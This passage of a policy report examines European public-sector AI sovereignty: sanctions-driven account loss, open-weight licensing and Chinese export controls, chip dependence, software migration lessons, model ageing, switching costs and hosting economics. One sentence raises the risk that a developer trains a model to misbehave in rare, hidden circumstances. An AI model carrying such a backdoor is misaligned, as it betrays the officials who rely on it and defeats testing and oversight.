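The difference matters for judging Microsoft's conduct but not much for judging the risk. Either way, an American legal order led a foreign official to lose a tool he needed, and neither he nor the court could appeal to a European judge to get it back. A few weeks before the report, Microsoft had promised to fight in court any government order to stop its cloud services in Europe. That would help against a sweeping order, but sanctions on one person are much harder to contest. In October 2025 *Handelsblatt*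 reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, the German open-source package that Hamburg is also considering.

An AI service tied to personal accounts could stop in the same way. A sanctioned judge would lose a foreign supplier's AI assistant along with the mailbox, but a model on the court's own servers has no account that the supplier could close.

### If the next open model does not come

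Having one model's weights does not guarantee a state access to the next, and many Europeans have already been excluded from new open-weight releases. Meta's licence for Llama 4, published in April 2025, grants no rights to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there, because the model handles images as well as text. A similar clause had applied to the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2. Before Llama 4, German federal projects had chosen Llama more often than any other model.

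The best open-weight models now come from China. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology that developers have already made public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

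A ministry that has already downloaded a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek would therefore keep it. But the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, not access through websites, apps and APIs. Foreigners could still send their questions to servers in China, while a government that wanted to run the newest model on its own servers, as sovereign hosting requires, might have to wait for a Chinese licence.

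How much a state would lose without Chinese models depends on the size of model it needs. In the tests that compared Apertus with its rivals, Google's Gemma 4 did about as well as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and both are small enough for a single server. An office that translates and summarises could move to Gemma with little loss. The loss would be greater for very large models and for agents that carry out long tasks, where Chinese models lead other open releases. An old model also goes out of date, and developers of serving software eventually stop testing new versions of their software with it.

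Some customers would rather avoid Chinese models from the start. Dominik Asam, SAP's finance chief, said in October 2026 that clients regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere unsuitable (EconoTimes, *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow*, 2026). Downloaded weights cannot send data by themselves, but the service around them can. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner acted against DeepSeek's app, which sent users' data to China, but not against its downloadable models.

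Two risks come with the weights, wherever the model runs. A model may give slanted answers about Chinese politics, and its developer could have trained it to misbehave in rare circumstances that ordinary tests would miss. The second risk matters more as officials let models act on files and send messages, and it applies to any model whose training outsiders cannot inspect, including American and European ones.

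### Chips, the layer nobody can download

Anyone can copy a published model, but chips have to be manufactured. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run large models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands and memory largely from South Korea. No country does all these steps at home, and publishing a chip's design would not give anyone the factory to make it.

A ban on chip sales takes effect slowly because a government keeps the chips it already owns. Data centres replace AI chips after roughly five years because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. A state that could no longer buy chips would still have its assistant, but it could not add users or run larger models, and its hardware would wear out. Hardware appears to be the main expense for KIPITZ. It is estimated at €40 million, more than 20 times the portal's budget for 2026, though the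 two figures cover different periods.

American export rules can limit those purchases, even for friendly countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including ten EU members, could buy AI chips almost freely. Most other countries, among them Poland, Austria, Portugal and Switzerland, were limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over two years, though approved companies could get more. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them. The rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so countries could not avoid the limits by buying directly from Taiwan.

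The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The limit would not have affected Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has 10,752 Nvidia chips, but it would have restricted a much larger successor. Switzerland had done nothing to provoke the limit. One administration wrote the rule and another withdrew it within four months, so a government planning a data centre for ten years can't rely on either decision.

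Germany's own "sovereign" capacity also depends on Nvidia. *For a sovereign Germany*, a Telekom announcement by Schindera, describes a €1 billion partnership in which Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia built an AI cloud for German industry and public bodies. The cloud was due to start operating in the first quarter of 2026, six months after it was conceived. German law covers the operator, and the short schedule shows how useful Nvidia's help is to a company that wants to open quickly.

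### Europe's planned gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 of the newest AI chips each. That is 25 times as many chips as SAP planned for OpenAI for Germany. The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost €3 billion to €5 billion.

By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. The bidders together wanted at least three million chips, but their proposals did not commit anyone to pay. The Commission planned the formal competition for the end of 2025, then postponed it to early 2026. In January 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, approved the necessary change to the rules of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. No site or chip supplier had been chosen by then.

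Under the new rules the EU will pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host countries must contribute at least as much. If both paid exactly 17% of a €4 billion project, public money would cover about €1.4 billion and investors would have to provide the other €2.6 billion. Most of the money would thus come from investors, and they would want customers who pay market prices.

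Most of that money would probably go to Nvidia, or to its American rival AMD, because no European company makes chips that could train a leading model. In 2025 the EU's EuroHPC awarded the Dutch company Axelera up to €61.6 million to develop Titania, a chip for running already trained models. That is about 0.3% of the gigafactory fund. Axelera will also need a foreign factory to make the chip.

Gigafactories and their operators would still be under the authority of European courts and regulators, and researchers could train models there that are too large for today's public supercomputers. Ministries would gain less unless they reserve capacity, because an assistant for civil servants needs steady computing power for years and a commercial operator will sell to whoever pays most. Governments that contribute to the cost could ask for guaranteed computing hours in return, and would have the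 most leverage before signing.

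## What the software cases share, and how AI models differ

Governments have more than twenty years of experience replacing Microsoft's programs, but most began running AI for their staff only after 2022. The software cases are a good guide to AI where the two technologies behave alike, but AI models differ from office software in how fast they age, what it costs to catch up, how hard they are to replace and how easily staff can avoid them.

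### The migrations side by side

| Administration | Cost | Dependence | Staff | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | €23 million to leave, by the city's count; roughly €72–82 million to return | Linux on 63% of computers in 2017, with the city's own developers behind it; now Microsoft again | Most dissatisfied with the city's IT in 2015 | Reversed in 2017, under a new mayor |
| French gendarmerie | Estimated savings of €7–24 million a year, unaudited | Linux on nearly 99% of computers; support from Canonical | 4.5 out of 5, by the project leader's own rating | Kept since 2008 |
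| Schwäbisch Hall | About €350 in licences saved per computer; support costs about the same as for Windows | Linux on the desks, Windows on a central server | Some lost productivity | Kept, as of 2022 |
| Schleswig-Holstein | €15 million a year saved, by the ministry's count; earlier spending unpublished | Microsoft's mail gone, its Office gone from nearly 80% of workstations outside the tax offices; Dataport and smaller firms instead | 49% positive in October 2026 | Kept so far |
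| French tax administration | No figure | LibreOffice, with Windows staying | As good as Microsoft Office for ordinary work, according to the head of IT | Kept |
| Austrian Armed Forces | Old licences cost €5.6 million a year; new costs unpublished | LibreOffice, with Windows staying | No survey | Kept for the first year |
| Vienna | No total | About 1,000 of 32,000 computers on free software in 2009 | Few departments volunteered | Shrunk |
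| German Foreign Office | No figure | About 2,900 of 11,000 computers on Linux | No survey | Reversed by 2011 |
| Russia | No total | Russian systems built on Linux; old copies of Windows remain | No survey | Deadlines slipped by years |
| China | No total | Kylin and UOS; some offices still had Windows in 2026 | No survey | In force, with a 2027 deadline |

The cost column has the weakest evidence. Only Munich has estimates for both leaving and returning, and no auditor has published a lifetime cost for any of the ten cases. Several of the judgments about staff come from people who ran the projects. Dependence and durability are easier to establish because the evidence for them comes from counts of computers and dated decisions.

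### What recurs, and the exceptions

Specialist applications that ran only on Windows hindered nearly every attempt to replace the operating system, but they don't determine the outcome on their own. Schwäbisch Hall, which had 84 applications, and Munich, which had about 850, both put such programs on central servers, but this worked only in Schwäbisch Hall. The gendarmerie avoided much of the problem by moving its applications into the browser first.

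Both formal reversals came after a period of running Windows and Linux side by side. But the gendarmerie also ran both systems, from 2008 to 2014, and Schwäbisch Hall took until 2010 to move its last large department. In these two cases the number of Windows computers kept falling, whereas in Munich more than a third of the computers still ran Windows eleven years after the first desks switched.

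Heavy customisation made Munich's system expensive to update, while the gendarmerie's lightly modified Ubuntu needed far fewer developers. Schwäbisch Hall is the exception. It managed its user accounts for years with software it had written itself and still kept Linux, since a small town can rely on a few capable people for a long time.

Central authority helped the gendarmerie and the Austrian forces, but it did not guarantee success. In Munich, departments with their own IT units were able to obstruct the council's order, and Russia's deadlines slipped even though the president had signed the decree. Voluntary migrations also had mixed results. Vienna's scheme attracted few departments, but Fontaine's migration lasted.

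Shared demand matters because suppliers adapt their programs for large groups of customers. The Foreign Office said it went back because no other ministry had followed it. Many Chinese suppliers adapted their software once the state guaranteed buyers. The gendarmerie managed without other buyers, mainly because it controlled so many of its own applications.

Having a reason other than price is the least reliable of these patterns. Munich, Schwäbisch Hall's larger counterpart in this respect, Schleswig-Holstein and the Austrian forces all wanted more control over their IT. But the gendarmerie's migration began when Microsoft's new terms added €120 to the cost of each computer, and Schwäbisch Hall started because money was short. A second motive can keep a project going when savings disappoint, but it was not enough to keep Munich's going.

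These conditions also overlap. The gendarmerie had nearly all the favourable ones at once, so the cases can't reveal how much each contributed.

### How fast a model ages

An office suite can stay usable for a decade. Schleswig-Holstein's Office 2016 was about ten years old and still worked when the state removed it from most computers in October 2025.

AI models fall behind much faster. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. An administration that had installed the best agent of autumn 2025 and kept it would, thirteen months later, have been using a tool that failed at most of what the newest one could do.

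Most office work is easier than those projects, though, and a model doesn't get worse at it with time. Ticino's translation service will translate a residence permit next year as well as it does today. An ageing model is therefore a bigger problem for long tasks carried out by agents than for translations and summaries.

A government that downloads its models starts a few months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap varies by skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber security tasks, and Britain's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A ministry that installs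 the best open model on the day of its release and replaces it once a year would be about 4 to 16 months behind in general ability. Security reviews and tenders would add to the delay.

Closed models also age because their developers withdraw them. Kim (2026) reports in *When the Model Retires* that the time between a model's release and its retirement has shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Office 2016 kept working after Microsoft stopped supporting it, but a hosted model stops working on the day its developer retires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI promises six months for its main models. German public tenders can take longer than either. A ministry that runs downloaded weights can choose when to replace them.

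### The cost of catching up

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper as developers find better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much cheaper. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and related each model's position to the computing used to train it:

capability = k × ln(computing) + b

Here k measures how much extra capability more computing brings, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was about 0.168. The computing needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

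e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If a training run costs €30 million today and the cost of reaching the same quality falls sixfold each year, a government could match that quality for €5 million by waiting one year, or about €0.8 million by waiting two.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues calculated k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their results range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier study that found two- to sixfold gains. If the gain were twofold each year, the €30 million run would still cost €7.5 million after two years.

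Waiting also buys only an old level of quality, because the frontier keeps moving. By the same estimates, frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, but better methods add only about 0.3 if computing stays the same. A government with a fixed amount of computing would thus lose about 0.25 units a year, or more than five months of frontier progress. To keep a constant distance, it would need

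e^((0.55 − 0.297) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 4.5

times as much computing every year. At constant chip prices, a €12 million run this year would have to become a €54 million run next year. Falling prices would help somewhat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, which would reduce next year's bill to about €42 million.

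The estimate covers the computing for the training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. Apertus shows how much those matter. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger Swiss model needed about

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10^24 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 4.8 × 10^24 for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, both from the summer of 2025. The Swiss team used more computing than either, but one of its business users put its model two years behind the best American ones. Differences in design, data and later training stages probably explain most of that gap. The sixfold saving is therefore available only to a team that knows the newest methods, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret. The saving doesn't extend to data either, as GPT-NL's team found when it had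 to ask for permission to use texts.

### Moving prompts, agents and tools

Munich's clerks had made more than 21,000 templates and macros by the time the city moved to Linux. The closest equivalents in AI are prompts and the agents and small automations that staff build on them. Several recent studies measured how changing the model affects them.

Simple tools are easy to move from one AI model to another. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that programmers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model, and analysed 3,933 of them in detail. The table gives the median number of lines that programmers added.

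| Kind of application | Lines added |
|---|---|
| Prompts only | 6 |
| Agents that use tools | 63 |
| Search in a document collection | 155 |
| Model with further training on the owner's data | 693 |

Most of the small changes just replaced the model's name. An application with its own further-trained model needed more than a hundred times as much new code, so customisation makes changes more work here, as it did in Munich.

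Kim also estimates that 82% of the changes came after the old model had shut down. That figure overstates the damage, since less than half of these late changes repaired something broken and many of the projects on GitHub are small. Longer notice made a large difference. Only 13% of programmers acted late after OpenAI gave a one-year warning about one of its services, compared with 89% after Anthropic's warnings of two to four months. Programmers whose applications used a software layer for calling different models had less work to do but were no more punctual. Only 8% of programmers switched to another company's models, so most of these changes provide little evidence about the harder case of leaving a supplier.

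One company, Verint, did leave a closed model for an open-weight one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues at Verint, 2026) describes the switch in detail. Verint is an American firm whose system answers questions for customer service staff in 5.3 million chats a month, and it has to replace its models about once a year. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement, the team compared possible successors on a few hundred questions and chose Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B for most of the work. Of the finalists, only Qwen was available in every region the company served outside the United States. The team dropped OpenAI's open-weight models because they did not reliably produce the required file format. The team also tested rewritten prompts with the new models, but the old prompt worked about as well as any of them.

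Prompts don't always carry over so well. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that the software firm Tursio's old prompts passed 98% of its tests on one newer OpenAI model and 97.3% on another. Tursio had to rewrite some of them to get back to 100%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for one model and tried them on others. The prompts improved results in 31 of 49 pairings and made them worse in 16.

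A model's average score can also rise while it gets worse at some tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each. The score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, yet the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the tasks. With the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but barely fell when markers overlooked small differences in format. A clerk might not notice such differences, but benefits software that expects a particular layout could stop working. File formats were also a source of lock-in for office desktop software.

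Agents are the most complicated case, because an agent consists of a model and a framework, the program that gives the model tools and keeps it working step by step. Frameworks seem to remain useful when the model changes. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved a framework using one model, and the improved framework raised the success rate of six other models by about ten percentage points on average. *Harness^2* (2026) found smaller gains when settings refined for a Google model were used with three others.

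Further training for one framework can make a model hard to use in another. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested a model that solved 52.6% of a set of programming tasks in the framework it had trained for but only 8.4% in a second, mainly because the second framework could not read its commands. The base model, without this training, fell only from 29.0% to 18.4%. Training in varied set-ups may reduce the problem. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model works well across eight set-ups after such training. But this is the developer's own test, and a model with varied training in the DCAS study still did much worse in two of the frameworks.

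The choice of agent framework can also make a government dependent on one model vendor. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the code of eleven coding agents. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's agents connect to their makers' own models, while open ones such as OpenHands and Aider use a common layer that connects to more than a hundred models. A ministry that wants to be able to change models should therefore check which ones the agent's code supports before it checks the model's licence.

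Researchers disagree about how strong this lock-in is. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that customers are less locked in to AI suppliers than to business applications, since several companies offer similar models. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering many models to developers, concludes that users tend to stay with the first model that solves their problem. Between May and September 2025, closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two shares don't cover quite the same models, but buyers evidently moved a great deal of work within a year, far faster than in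 any desktop migration. These buyers had chosen a marketplace built for switching, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that large organisations with tested integrations move more slowly.

AI may also make switching cheaper, including for old office software. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes lock-in caused by the labour of switching, such as converting data and testing connections, from lock-in caused by what everyone else uses. Agents can do much of the labour. An AI coding assistant is listed as co-author on 43% of the changes Kim collected. A similar tool could probably rewrite many of Munich's macros, but it could not have made the suppliers of the city's specialist applications support Linux.

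### Staff who bring their own AI

A Munich clerk who disliked LibreOffice could complain or ask for an exception, but could not easily install Word. An official who dislikes the approved AI assistant can open ChatGPT on a phone. Surveys suggest that many do use outside AI tools, though often because their employer offers none.

The largest survey is Public First's Google-sponsored *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which covers 3,335 public servants in ten countries. More than 70% use AI, but only 18% think governments use it effectively, according to ITIF (2026). In workplaces with few approved tools and little guidance, 64% use personal logins for AI at work and 70% use it without their manager knowing. Those two figures come from *U.K. Government AI Adoption*, a page by Kiteworks, a security firm that benefits from alarm about the subject.

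Other surveys have smaller or narrower samples:

- Thomson Reuters found in 2026 that about 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved, against 34% across all industries.
- KPMG (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools. Only 22% of public organisations there had adopted AI.
- In a New Zealand union's survey of 900 members, 94% said they had started using AI on their own initiative, and 58% had not heard from their employer what they must not upload, according to NZ Herald.

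The percentages differ partly because the surveys count different people. Canada's figure of half is a share of those who already use AI, while the 64% figure applies only to poorly equipped workplaces.

These surveys are better evidence that approved tools are missing than that people resist bad ones. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* says that unapproved use continues even where agencies provide a tool. Among British technology workers, who are not officials, 27% called unapproved tools faster and easier, and 22% found the approved systems inefficient (TechRound). According to Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis*, when Public First asked public servants what would help them, 38% wanted clear guidance, 36% easier tools, 34% assurance about privacy and only 12% a dedicated budget.

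The software cases suggest that the problem will be worse where a new tool replaces one that staff already use. Fitzgerald and colleagues found less trouble where an open-source program did not replace anything. Where it did, users felt that management had taken the better program away, and some thought free software made their own work look less valuable. Staff who already use ChatGPT will judge a new AI assistant against it, even if it is the first their office has introduced. The French government has told civil servants not to use ChatGPT, so they have lost a tool they had.

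Unapproved use also undermines the purpose of a sovereign tool. If half the staff ignore a national assistant and paste case files into a foreign chatbot through personal accounts, the state depends on a foreign supplier without a contract. The number of official accounts would not reveal this. Munich's council, by contrast, learned of staff complaints through surveys and requests for Microsoft Office.

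### What it costs for 30,000 employees

Take an administration of 30,000 people, about the size of Schleswig-Holstein's. It can buy subscriptions, host an open-weight model or train a new model every year. The example makes these assumptions and counts a dollar as a euro:

- **Use.** Each employee makes ten requests a day on 220 working days, or 66 million requests a year. Each request takes 6,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which is what Tripathi and colleagues report for Tursio's search tool.
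- **Subscriptions.** A seat costs €20 a month.
- **Hosting.** A fifth of each day's requests arrive in the busiest hour. A server with eight AI chips produces 2,500 tokens of output a second, and a chip costs €2 an hour to rent, day and night. Ten people at €100,000 each run the service.
- **Training.** A run takes 6 million chip hours, as Apertus's did, and needs 40 people. The administration then hosts the result.

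The busiest hour determines how many chips the administration needs:

60,000 requests × 1,000 tokens ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 16,700 tokens a second

That is seven servers. With one spare, the administration needs 64 chips, which cost about €1.1 million a year.

| Option | Licences or computing | Staff | Total a year | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | €7.2 million | Not counted | €7.2 million | €240 |
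| Hosting an open-weight model | €1.1 million | €1 million | €2.1 million | €70 |
| Training yearly, then hosting | €13.1 million | €5 million | €18.1 million | €600 |

Hosting looks cheapest, but its cost depends heavily on the assumptions. At the roughly $7 an hour that South Korea's ministry pays for chips, hosting would cost about €4.9 million. If agents multiplied the number of tokens by ten, the administration would need 640 chips and pay about €12 million even at the lower price, though a supplier of subscriptions would probably also raise its prices or limit use. The hosting figure also leaves out the costs of security certification and of connecting the assistant to the state's files.

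The rented servers could produce about ten times as much text in a year as the employees request, because offices close at night and at weekends. A commercial provider fills those hours with other customers' requests. At the 2025 average prices on OpenRouter, the same 462 billion tokens would cost about $106,000 with open models and $860,000 with closed ones, excluding staff and application costs. Prices have since changed and vary widely between models. In July 2026 the median open-weight frontier model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less, according to the investor Tunguz. Several administrations sharing one service could keep the chips busier, especially if they ran large jobs such as scanning archives at night.

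Training becomes cheaper per person as more people share it. The training run, its team and the hosting team cost €17 million a year however many people use the model, and each user adds about €37 for chips. Compared with subscriptions at €240, training breaks even at

€17 million ÷ (€240 − €37) ≈ 84,000 employees

A large German state or a group of small countries could reach that number. But training a model can't be cheaper than hosting one someone else has published, because the administration has to host its own model too. For 30,000 employees, the difference is €16 million a year. That money pays for a team that can train the next model and for knowledge of what went into the current one.
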